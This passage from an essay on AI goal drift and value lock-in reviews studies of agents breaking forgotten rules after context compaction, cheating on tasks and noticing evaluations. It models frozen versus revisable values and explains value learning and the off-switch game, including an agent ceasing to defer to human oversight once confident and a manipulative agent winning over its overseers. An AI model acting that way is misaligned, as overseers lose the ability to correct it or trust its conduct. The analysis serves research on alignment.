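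More frequent compaction had little effect on how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks. The agents could reread their own files to see what they were building, but the rules weren't in those files. An overseer who looked only at task scores would therefore have missed the loss of the rules.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The sessions contained 269 instructions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If the forest agent's summaries were like this, they would usually include the oaks but often leave out a rule against spraying near streams.

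In the program-building tasks, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing a rule doesn't explain why they began. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the effect of losing a rule more directly. Chen gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, compacted the context, and then asked for something the rule forbade. Seven models never broke a rule while they could still see it, but after ordinary compaction they broke rules in 30% of 189 episodes.

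In a sample of 81 compacted episodes, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary included it, and in 40% of the 63 where the summary left it out. The violation rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time after reading its own summaries, but 53% of the time after reading DeepSeek's. The summaries in these experiments were deliberately short, and when Chen allowed 300 words instead of 15, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

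Rules backed by training lasted much better. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing someone's social security number. When Chen put the company policies in a system prompt that compaction didn't change, violations didn't rise.

That remedy would help less in a design like the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, where reviewers judge an expert system's decisions from short summaries. A summary may leave out the rule that a decision breaks, and the reviewers would then have no reason to object.

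### Drift or adaptation?

All these scores are based on the assumption that the agent should have stuck to its prompt. That assumption is clearly right when an agent forgets why it was managing a fund, but less clearly right when it learns something new. In the coding experiment, the strongest comments included claims that outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law and that the company faced major fines. An operator who learned this might well want the agent to ignore the original rule and anonymise the data. Some of the violations might therefore not count as value drift under the test used earlier.

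Keeping a goal can also count as a failure. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers count this as a failure to adopt the new goal, though it would be a success if the only criterion were whether the agent kept its original goal.

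*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that testers have no accepted criterion for goal drift. It describes an agent that reorders military priorities during an operation. The agent may have received new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted, and an observer would see the same reordering in both cases.

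Drift is also hard to catch while it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible, and trains a second agent to spot and correct it. That agent still needs a way to learn which departures were bad.

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether agents kept to their plan and whether they kept to their goal while building video games from written specifications. The benchmark has 108 tasks, and a typical build took about three to eight hours, depending on the model, with several compactions. A language model reviewed samples of each agent's work and judged whether the work followed the agent's original plan and whether it still served the task, including any changes approved since the start.

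Over full runs, the share of work that served the task was 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all the sampled work still served the task. Most of the unplanned work came from additions approved after the agent wrote its plan, so Bai and colleagues call it adaptation.

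Kimi K3's lapses were mostly breaches of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when it was supposed to be planning. Excluding these breaches raises its score to 99.3%. Compaction is unlikely to have caused the lapses, because on the largest tasks its score was lowest in the first quarter of the run.

These are the most reassuring results so far, and they come from some of the newest models. But nothing in the task pushed the agents towards a different goal. An approved change could also count as part of the task, whereas an agent working alone for centuries would have nobody to approve its changes.

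### Agents that reconsider their priorities

A capable agent needs to be able to abandon a plan that isn't working. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how that ability might threaten the agent's goal. Suppose the forest agent has a stack of aims: preserve the forest, stop the beetles, spray the valley, order the spray. If the spray doesn't work, the agent should step back and reconsider the aims above it.

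An ideal planner would reconsider an aim whenever doing so would change what it does next. Suppose an agent has a final goal that it would reject on examination. If the agent were bad at stepping back, it might never examine the goal and would go on behaving well. A better planner would eventually reconsider all its goals, including the final one, and might suddenly drop that goal. Such a goal was never reflectively stable, in the sense used earlier, but nobody would have noticed while the agent left it unexamined.

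For this to happen, the agent must step back to reconsider when it should, and its preferences must change when it examines them. Lucassen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for both.

To test whether models can step back and reconsider their approach, they asked the models to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula if that failed. They interrupted each solution at many points and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it actually switched, roughly as the theory predicts for an imperfect planner. GPT-3.5-turbo didn't show this pattern.

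The test of preferences used cards from the game Dominion. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers card A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers looked for cycles in 50 random sets of six cards, then asked the model whether it wanted to remove them. GPT-4 always chose to remove them, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

The paper concludes that both risk factors increased with capability. The evidence on stepping back supports this better than the evidence on preferences. GPT-4 started with far fewer preference cycles, so by that count its preferences were more stable, and the researchers say it isn't clear how to interpret this. A player who fixes an inconsistent ranking of cards still wants to win the game, so removing a cycle is closer to repairing a subgoal than to giving up a final goal.

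The game-building results suggest that an agent can step back and reconsider its plan without reconsidering its final goal. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan but didn't abandon the game it had to build. However, nobody asked it to consider whether the game was worth building, so the result doesn't rule out the mechanism that Lucassen and colleagues describe.

### From hours to millions of years

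Even an agent with a perfect record in such tests could still drift substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs without a wrong purchase are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1.2% per run. At that rate, an agent that did one such run a day would have about a 1% chance of keeping its goal for a year, if every failure was permanent. A million years contains about a billion eight-hour runs. For the goal to have an even chance of surviving them all, the failure rate would have to be about 6 in 10 billion per run.

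The assumption that changes in an agent's goals are permanent is too pessimistic for today's agents, because the next run can start from the same weights and a clean prompt. It is more realistic for agents that carry memories from one run to the next. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent can change while its software stays the same, so the agent in use may differ from the one that passed the test. A superintelligence that rewrote itself would change much more than its memories.

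Tests are also a poor guide to an agent that recognises them. Menon and colleagues found some transcripts in which a model noted that it might be in an evaluation, which they suggest could have affected which instructions it followed. A superintelligence would probably be much better at noticing that it was being tested.

The experiments are more useful as evidence about particular ways to fail. They show that an agent can see its goal and still imitate a predecessor that ignored it, and that a summary can keep a task but omit the limits on it. A superintelligence might be too capable to make either mistake, but anyone who relies on this should explain why, because models that could find the right goal didn't always follow it, even when they had resisted every direct attempt to talk them out of it.

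The experiments also do not test the argument for goal preservation, because the agents in the fund never had to choose whether to let their final goals change. Most of their drift looks like habit or confusion, which better foresight might correct.

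## Is it dangerous to forbid an agent's values to change?

Designers might want to forbid any change to an agent's goal after seeing agents forget their rules and copy each other's bad habits. This could prevent a good deal of drift, but it would also stop the agent from correcting a goal that was wrong from the start.

Suppose the forest agent's designers mistakenly believe that all fungus harms trees, so they add a term to its formula that subtracts points for living fungus in the soil. Oaks depend on fungi that grow around their roots and bring them water and minerals. If fighting fungus were only a subgoal, the agent would give it up as soon as it learned this. But the designers have made it a final goal, so the agent has to weigh living fungus against dead oaks. If the fungus term has enough weight, the agent will sterilise the soil.

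The case against a ban on change has five premises:

1. An agent that runs for long enough will meet surprises.
2. Some surprises will show that its goal was badly described or rested on a false belief.
3. An agent that may not revise its goal will go on pursuing the mistake with all the skill it has.
4. The only sure way for the agent to avoid such surprises is to stop exploring.
5. An agent that stops exploring faces other dangers.

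If all five premises are true, the ban is dangerous whether or not the agent explores. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect surprises, so the argument depends mostly on the other four.

### How a goal can be wrong

Most of the writing on premise 2 is about moral mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that human values are always incomplete, because people can never specify everything they want. Whoever writes an AI's goal therefore leaves out things people will later think important. For example, a system built in 2026 might give too little weight to digital minds or to people in the far future. Even if people recognise the omission by 2050, the system may by then be too entrenched to change.

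*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also argues that it is dangerous to let any set of values become permanently entrenched. Its example is an advanced AI trained in the 1960s, which would have picked up moral views that many people then saw nothing wrong with and that most now reject. People in the future may likewise reject views that seem harmless today.

The 1960s example is good evidence that today's values contain mistakes, but it doesn't show how many or how serious they are. This argument also depends on values having improved since then, not merely changed. Someone who thinks there is no moral progress could reply that people in 2050 will disagree with us without being any more correct.

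An essay published by the Lifeboat Foundation gives a reason that doesn't depend on moral progress. Designers choose a goal with certain resources, methods and affected people in mind, and the goal suits only those. An agent that discovers new means therefore also needs a richer understanding of its ends. For example, if the climate warms so much that the 400 species can survive only further north, the forest agent's formula will still count only populations inside the old boundary. The agent might refrigerate the whole valley instead of planting the same trees 200 kilometres away. The designers would think this absurd even if their moral views hadn't changed.

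Given premise 3, such mistakes become more serious as the agent becomes more capable. An early forest agent whose formula penalizes fungus can spray only a few hectares, and its overseers will probably notice the sick trees. A later one could clear the whole valley of fungus in an afternoon. It may know why the designers added the fungus term and that they were wrong about the biology. But this knowledge doesn't affect the score, and the ban prevents the agent from using it to change the formula.

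### The cost of stopping

An agent could try to avoid the problem by halting philosophy and technology, but *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that the agent might then be unable to leave Earth in time.

How much this matters depends on the horizon. An agent that needs to last only a million years can ignore the Sun. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of an impact in that time is about 1%. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive such an impact, because the main danger is dust that blocks sunlight for a few years, and machines can use other sources of energy. The forest needs light, so its agent would need either lamps for the valley or a good seed bank. Premise 5 is therefore rather weak over a million years, but it is very strong over a trillion, because an agent that never leaves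 Earth will certainly lose the forest in that time.

The agent could instead explore until it can travel between stars and then stop. This would save it from the Sun, but it would face surprises while learning to travel and more wherever it went. Even an agent that stays at home could be surprised by an asteroid or a visitor from another star. Premise 4 may therefore be too generous, because stopping exploration makes surprises rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

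Some people propose building superintelligent agents that always obey or depend on humans. In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tyler argues that such a dependency could eventually become a handicap. Humans travel badly in space, so an agent that must keep them around may never leave home, even if it is free to explore. It would then be exposed to large meteorites, and perhaps to aliens whose goals hold them back less. Tyler admits that contact with aliens any time soon is unlikely, and his argument about competition has little force while there are no competitors. He also judges the goal partly by how well it helps a civilisation compete, but someone who builds an agent to look after humans may reasonably think that outlasting them would defeat the purpose.

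### Dangerous to whom?

A ban on changing an agent's goal seldom endangers that goal, but it may endanger everyone else. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would refuse to change its utility function even without a ban, because a change would lower its score. When the forest agent sterilises the soil, the designers lose their oaks, but the agent hasn't failed at its goal, because its formula counts that as the best available outcome.

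In some cases, an agent that cares only about its present goal still has a reason to object to the ban. If the agent's new model of biology no longer includes species, a ban on restating the goal leaves it with nothing to pursue. In Miller and colleagues' scenario, programmers will switch off an agent unless its goals change. An agent that can't change them may get much less of what it wants than one that can. An agent may also protect its goal by refusing to explore, and then fail to save the forest from the Sun.

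The danger to everyone else is much broader, because it includes every case in which the agent succeeds at something people turn out not to want or that was never good for them. Suppose the forest agent kills beetles by the billion, and biologists later find that beetles suffer. The agent's formula doesn't include suffering, so the discovery gives it no reason to stop, however many people are upset.

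The agent can also endanger other people by trying to protect itself from surprises. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a powerful enough institution that refuses to investigate certain ideas could stop the rest of the world from investigating them too. This applies to a single superintelligence only if it is similarly dominant. The forest agent, for example, would have a reason to close other people's laboratories, because they are a likely source of designed trees. A frozen agent that doesn't dominate the world is less of a threat, because people can work around it or replace it.

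### Ulysses and the constitution

People sometimes forbid themselves to change their minds, often for good reasons. The philosopher Jon Elster called this precommitment. His standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering his ship onto their rocks. Ulysses told his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to untie him until they had passed the island.

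Ulysses' plan to be tied to the mast worked because he knew what would tempt him and roughly how long the temptation would last. His crew could still steer around an unexpected reef, and they could untie him afterwards. A permanent ban on changing an agent's values has none of these safeguards. The designers don't know what will tempt the agent, or whether a given change would corrupt its values or correct them, and the ban continues after the danger has passed. If the agent is more powerful than anyone else, nobody can steer it away from unforeseen dangers or lift the ban.

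Constitutions are a closer comparison because they are meant to last. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. Its drafters had good reason for this, having just seen a democracy vote away its own protections. But a ban on amendments can also protect something terrible. In March 1861, the United States Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

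In his later book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster came to doubt that constitutions are like Ulysses's ropes, because the people who write them are often trying to bind others. That was true in 1861, when the people with the most to lose from the Corwin Amendment had no vote on it. It would also be true of an agent with frozen values. Its designers might live under those values for a few decades, but everyone born later would live under them without having agreed to them.

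People can also get around a bad constitutional clause in ways that may not work with a frozen agent. Judges can read the clause in a new way, legislators can ignore it, and as a last resort people can overthrow the government and start again. Overthrowing a superintelligence would be harder, and one that enforced the Corwin Amendment would have been much harder to defeat than the Confederate army. If the ban covers only the agent's stored formula, the agent might still read "fungus" as "harmful fungus" and so leave the roots alone. If the ban also covers how the agent interprets the formula, it can't make that correction.

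### The ethics of value lock-in

Most concern about frozen values has been about value lock-in across a whole civilisation. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which is still soft enough to shape but may set into something beautiful or deformed, or may shatter. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, points out that his argument rests on contentious claims, including that society is now fairly easy to shape and that history tends to go from early plasticity to later rigidity.

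MacAskill expects advanced AI to make lock-in possible because software can copy itself and need never die. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book, Robin Hanson replies that immortality isn't enough to keep values fixed, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal, and so does software. Hanson thinks MacAskill's scenario needs one power with stable values to take over the world, and he expects even that power to face competition from aliens within roughly a billion years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* is closer to MacAskill's view. It argues that several events with extremely persistent effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including the creation of institutions that use AGI to enforce their rules.

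In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in as key features of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* instead defines it by how likely change is, because it is often unclear who counts as able to make a change. The forest agent, for example, may be able to edit its goal yet certain never to do so. The paper acknowledges that its definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze one's first guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a good argument.

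That difference matters ethically. Stable values are a sign of success if a society has considered every serious objection to them, but values that nobody may object to could look just as stable and be badly wrong. Ord's book describes a "desired dystopia", in which people are misguided in wanting the world they have and could have had something far better. Nobody there would campaign for change, so an overseer who relied on complaints would find nothing to correct.

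MacAskill thinks people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox". He suggests protecting free speech, encouraging political experiments, and even limiting how populous any one country may become. His ideal is a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible.

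Hanson thinks that trying to prevent value lock-in could cause it, because a power strong enough to organise a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, would also be strong enough to freeze everyone's values. He also doubts that deliberation by experts has ever changed values much. His first objection is hard to answer, because the people in charge of the reflection would have to give up control at the end, and they might have become attached to their own conclusions. But if nobody is in charge, competition may decide which values survive, and those needn't be the values people would choose on reflection.

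Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that openness to change may need active protection. A society that rejects lock-in can always change its mind later, and has more chances to do so the longer it lasts, while one that chooses lock-in may need only a few years to make it permanent. He considers lock-in scary by default, though he allows that some kinds, such as permanent protection of human rights, could be good. Individual agents may also tend to settle on fixed goals, as described earlier. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* gives a further reason to expect this, arguing that stable goals make an agent better at steering the future. If so, an agent's values could become fixed even if nobody forbids them to change.

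### A model with two states

The argument so far shows that fixing an agent's values is dangerous, but letting them change might be worse. A simple model with invented numbers can show what the comparison depends on.

Suppose an agent's values are always either right or wrong. They are right if its designers would endorse them after learning everything the agent now knows. Both a frozen agent and an open one start with the right values and meet the same surprises.

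The frozen agent's values never change, but each surprise has a 1% chance of showing that they were badly described. Once that happens, they stay wrong. The chance that they are still right after n surprises is:

Fₙ = 0.99ⁿ

The open agent can revise its values, so it can also revise them badly. Each surprise has a 3% chance of making its values wrong, perhaps because someone tricks it or because it reasons poorly. But if its values are already wrong, each surprise has a 20% chance of leading it to repair them. Its chance of being right therefore changes like this:

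Oₙ₊₁ = 0.97 × Oₙ + 0.2 × (1 − Oₙ)

This settles down at the point where mistakes and repairs balance, which is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.03), or about 87%.

| Surprises so far | Frozen values right | Open values right | Open values right if repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 73.7% |
| 13 | 87.8% | 87.4% | 67.3% |
| 14 | 86.9% | 87.3% | 65.3% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 87.0% | 21.8% |
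| 100 | 36.6% | 87.0% | 4.8% |

The frozen agent is more likely to have the right values until the 14th surprise. After that, the open agent is more likely to have them. By the hundredth surprise, its chance is 87%, compared with 37% for the frozen agent, even though the open agent makes mistakes three times as often.

Whether freezing an agent's values is better depends on how many surprises it meets, not how many years it lasts. An agent that stops exploring after ten surprises does slightly better with frozen values, however long it lasts. So a designer who freezes an agent's values also has a reason to stop it from exploring, but stopping exploration exposes the agent to the dangers in premise 5. An agent that explores for millions of years will probably meet far more than 14 surprises, though later ones may be less disturbing if most of the important discoveries come early.

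The model also assumes that both agents start with the right values. If there were only a 50% chance of that, the frozen agent's chance of having the right values would fall to 49.5% after one surprise, while the open agent's would rise to 58.5%. With these numbers, the open agent is ahead from the first surprise unless the designers are at least 91% sure that they got the values right. The examples about the 1960s and the far future suggest few designers should be that sure.

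A long reflection helps with mistakes that people can find before they freeze the agent's values, but judging by the model, it helps much less with later surprises. If the agent stays open to change for a hundred surprises and then freezes its values, it has an 87% chance of freezing the right ones, but after another hundred surprises the chance that they are still right is 32%. MacAskill wants the reflection to come before humanity spreads across the stars. That would prevent some irreversible mistakes, but people can't reflect in advance on discoveries they will make only by leaving Earth.

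### When mistakes can't be undone

The open agent does better only because it can repair its mistakes. The last column of the table gives its chance of being right if it can never repair one. In that case the frozen agent is more likely to be right at every horizon, and after 100 surprises its chance is 37%, compared with 5% for the open agent.

The same column gives the chance that the open agent has never gone wrong. That is the figure to use if a single mistake would be irreversible, for example if the agent would kill everyone the first time its values went wrong. With a 20% chance of repair at each surprise, a mistake lasts for five surprises on average, which could give a superintelligence plenty of time to do permanent damage.

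The frozen agent's mistakes may be just as deadly, but in this model it makes fewer of them. In practice, only some mistakes will be reversible. If one in ten of the open agent's mistakes is permanent, its chance of being right after 100 surprises falls from 87% to 67%, still well above the frozen agent's 37%. If one in three is permanent, it falls to 36%, and the two agents are about equal.

The irreversible cases are a reason to restrict the agent's actions more tightly than its values. An agent might be free to decide that manufactured oaks count as oaks but have to wait a century before cutting down the last natural ones. If the decision was a mistake, the agent could correct it while the forest still existed. With a frozen agent, the delay would also reduce the harm from surprises, but only if someone else could use the time to stop it, since it would never change its own mind.

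### A fixed goal allows flexible means

Defenders of fixed goals can object to premise 3, since an agent can respond to new information by changing its subgoals. On this view, an agent that seems to need new values usually just needs better ways to achieve the ones it has.

The objection is right about many cases, and it gives designers a good reason to put as little as possible into the final goal. But they have to know which parts to leave out. The designers included the fungus term in the formula because they didn't realise they had mistaken a means for an end. If asked, they might have said they hated fungus for its own sake. Changing the means also can't add something the goal never mentioned, such as the suffering of beetles.

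The objection is stronger if the final goal refers to what people would want if they knew more. Learning that fungi help oaks could then change the agent's whole plan without changing its goal. Forbidding changes to that goal would protect a way of finding out what matters, rather than a list written beforehand. Whether anyone can build such an agent is a separate question.

### Openness invites manipulation

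Another reply is that even if all five premises are true, openness would be no safer. If an agent can revise its values in response to arguments, people have a reason to produce arguments that serve their own interests. The mining company that wants the forest's minerals could persuade the agent instead of having to defeat it. An agent free to choose its own values might also choose none that are good for us. Totschnig, who thinks such freedom is possible, asks how confident we can be that the law the agent chooses would include respect for human beings.

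In this model, the open agent does better than the frozen one even under a lot of ordinary manipulation. With the chance of repair still at 20%, the chance of a mistake would have to rise from 3% to about 35% per surprise before the open agent did as badly as the frozen one after 100 surprises. But a competent manipulator would also lower the chance of repair. Once the mining company had persuaded the agent to give up the forest, it would want to freeze the agent's values before anyone could change the agent's mind. If each surprise carried even a 1% chance of a permanent takeover like this, so that a third of the open agent's mistakes were permanent, the agent would lose almost all of its advantage by the hundredth surprise.

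The people who are supposed to repair the agent's values may themselves be manipulated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that in a world full of persuasive AI systems, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they talk to most. If the forest agent convinces its overseers that manufactured oaks are better than real ones, they will no longer see anything to repair, and the chance of repair will fall without any mistake becoming obvious. After 100 surprises, the open agent needs a repair chance of about 1.7% per surprise to match the frozen one. It can reach that with quite poor oversight, but not if it has thoroughly won over its overseers.

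So the comparison depends less on how often an agent goes wrong when its values can change than on whether something it can't influence will correct it. That might be evidence about the forest or a group of people, though a superintelligence could influence most people.

### Some values may deserve protection

The remaining reply is that premise 2 may not hold for some values, because some goals may be so well understood that no surprise will ever show them to be mistaken. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people might want to enshrine certain basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from being locked in later. It also mentions outcomes that many groups would agree must not happen even once, such as the use of weapons that could bring down civilisation.

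In the model, a designer who is more than 87% sure that no surprise could ever make a value wrong should freeze it, because even allowing for the cases where the designer is mistaken, the frozen value is more likely to be right in the long run than one left open to change. That much confidence seems reasonable for a rule against exterminating humanity, but quite unreasonable for a complete account of how people should live, or even for a list of 400 species.

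Even a short prohibition can forbid the wrong thing. Engineers have considered using nuclear explosions to deflect asteroids, so an agent with an absolute ban on nuclear explosives might have to let one hit Earth, even though its designers imposed the ban to prevent mass killing. A ban on the killing itself would handle this case better, but the agent would have to interpret it, and new situations may make it unclear what counts as killing. For example, if people can make copies of their minds, the agent would have to decide whether deleting one of two identical copies kills somebody.

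*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect human rights from a coup or a flipped bit while still letting the institution revise them as its understanding of rights improved. But many of the methods for preventing drift, such as nightly resets, also prevent improvement. The institution would have to decide in advance which changes count as reflection, and that decision could be mistaken.

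Another possibility is to protect a value for a limited time. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. The United States Constitution did this when it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until the same year. The clause protected a terrible practice, but it expired, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. An expiry date on the protection of an agent's values would likewise limit the harm if those values were wrong, but it would also give anyone who wants to change good values a date to prepare for. The agent might prepare for that date too, since its reasons for keeping a goal are also reasons to extend the ban on changing it.

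## Can an agent be built to revise its values safely?

An agent has a reason to extend a ban on changing its goal only if it would lose something by the change. Designers could try to remove that reason by giving the agent a fixed standard instead of a settled goal. The standard might be what people would want for the forest if they knew more, and the agent would work out which goal meets it. The term that penalises fungus would then be a poor guess at that goal, and the agent would gain by dropping it.

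### Learning the goal

LessWrong's reference page *value learning* traces this design to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. A value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it weights each candidate by the probability it would have after everything the agent did and saw in a possible future:

value of an action = Σ P(h | action) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

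Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. The outer sum runs over possible histories and the inner one over candidate functions.

Suppose the forest agent has two candidate formulas. Formula A subtracts points for fungus, while formula B counts only species. Sterilising the soil is worth 8 under A and −20 under B, and leaving it alone is worth 0 under both. If the agent gives A a probability of 90%, sterilising now has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. If it can first find out which formula is right, it will sterilise only if the answer is A, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent therefore expects to gain 2 points by asking first, and it has no reason to resist the answer.

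The agent's estimate of its goal can change, but the rule it uses to turn evidence into probabilities, P(U | h), stays fixed. Writing that rule is the hard part. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) discusses Bostrom's version of the design and objects that it shifts most of the problem rather than solving it, since nobody knows how to specify the standard or how the agent should update on it.

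A poorly designed learning rule can also give the agent an incentive to choose what it learns. Suppose the rule tells the forest agent to believe the first person it asks. If the agent can score at most 6 by protecting the original forest but up to 9 by growing a copy elsewhere, it will ask the mining company, which always recommends the copy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) establishes when some types of agent have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. A rule that treats answers as evidence would also help. If the company would recommend the copy whatever the truth was, its answer is not evidence and should not change the agent's probabilities.

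### Treating the stated goal as evidence

People write a goal with particular conditions in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent interpret the stated goal in light of those conditions and treat it as evidence about the real goal.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and forgets that lava exists. Her reward function therefore has no sensible value for lava, and a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in. The proposed robot instead assumes that Alice chose a reward that worked well where she tested it:

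P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the test conditions)

β is the robot's estimate of how well Alice writes rewards. No test map contained lava, so adding a penalty for lava to her reward would not have changed the robot's behaviour on those maps. The robot therefore treats the rewards with and without the penalty as equally likely to be what she intended.

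A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava can still cross it. Suppose it thinks a step on lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and that crossing saves it 2 points. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst case among its plausible rewards. For crossing, that is −10 + 2 = −8, so the robot goes round. In their simulations, these robots drove into lava much less often than robots that took their given reward literally. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mislabel lava as the target.

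This method suits possibilities the designers failed to consider, such as a copy of the forest on another planet. Their formula gives the copy a value of zero, but the agent shouldn't trust that zero, because a formula that counted populations anywhere would have led to the same behaviour when the designers wrote theirs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot, which plans for the worst case, would avoid even a giant pot of gold if it were unfamiliar. They expect that the robot will have to ask its designers about new cases, but the forest agent can't do that once its designers are dead. After a million years of exploring, nearly everything the agent could do might be something they never tested. To plan for the worst case, the agent also needs something to compare its plans with. Comparing plans with typical behaviour in the test conditions worked best in the simulations,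 perhaps because the new maps were so similar to the old ones. The agent couldn't make a similar comparison on a planet with no soil.

### What people would want if they knew more

Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way to find the right values instead of a list of them. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI would act on the wishes that people would share if they knew more and had thought for longer.

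Nobody knows how to write such a standard down. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, notes that coherent extrapolated volition doesn't look like a simple function of sensor data, or of whatever the world turns out to be made of. The difficulty of defining it in terms of what the world is made of is a form of ontological crisis, since "person" and "want" may fit a future physics no better than "oak" does. The extrapolated volition may also depend on the order in which the imagined people learn things.

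Petersen is more hopeful, because he thinks that learning a final goal already involves something like ethics. He starts from a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma, which is closely related to the finality argument that Totschnig opposes. The dilemma is that a change of final goal seems either arbitrary or a sign that the real goal was something else. Yet people do seem to learn better goals. Most readers think Ebenezer Scrooge has improved, for example, when he comes to value warm company over money.

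Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of filling in vague ends. The standard for filling them in is coherence, or how well all the agent's beliefs and aims fit together, and any of these can be revised. He thinks coherence has enough content to guide an agent, for example by ruling out demanding paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres while also forbidding them, but is too formal to count as a goal.

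Petersen then extends the reasoning to other minds. A planning agent has to coordinate with its later selves, and software that copies itself will find no sharp distinction between its later selves and its descendants, or between its earlier selves and its designers. So it will fill in its vague goal by asking what its designers wanted, then what the people who shaped them wanted, until it is reconciling everyone's aims. Petersen thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

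The backward step looks weak. An agent protects its goal in its successors because doing so serves its present goal, but serving its designers need not. The agent with the fungus term can know why its designers added it and still sterilise the soil. Their intentions help only where the goal leaves a question open, such as whether a manufactured oak is an oak, and even there the agent must have some reason to use them to settle it. Petersen also allows that an agent with a simple, precisely specified goal would have nothing to learn.

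### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its goal may let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent with three options. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The agent aims to benefit the human but isn't certain that its plan will.

Suppose the forest agent wants to replace the oaks with its fungus-proof tree. There is a 0.6 probability that people would be glad of this, in which case the plan is worth 10. Otherwise it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a fully informed human, she allows the plan only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

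As the agent grows more confident, it gains less by asking a human, and the human's mistakes can make asking worse than not asking. In the last column, the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 97% | 9.1 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
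| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 99%, the agent does better by acting without the fallible human. Asking helps when she stops a bad plan and hurts when she blocks a good one. With error rate e and probability p that the plan is good, the agent stops asking once:

p ÷ (1 − p) > 2 × (1 − e) ÷ e

The 2 reflects that a bad outcome loses twice as much as a good one gains. At a 5% error rate, the agent stops deferring when it is about 97.4% confident, and at a 30% error rate it stops at about 82%.

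Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for an agent whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × r − |μ| × c

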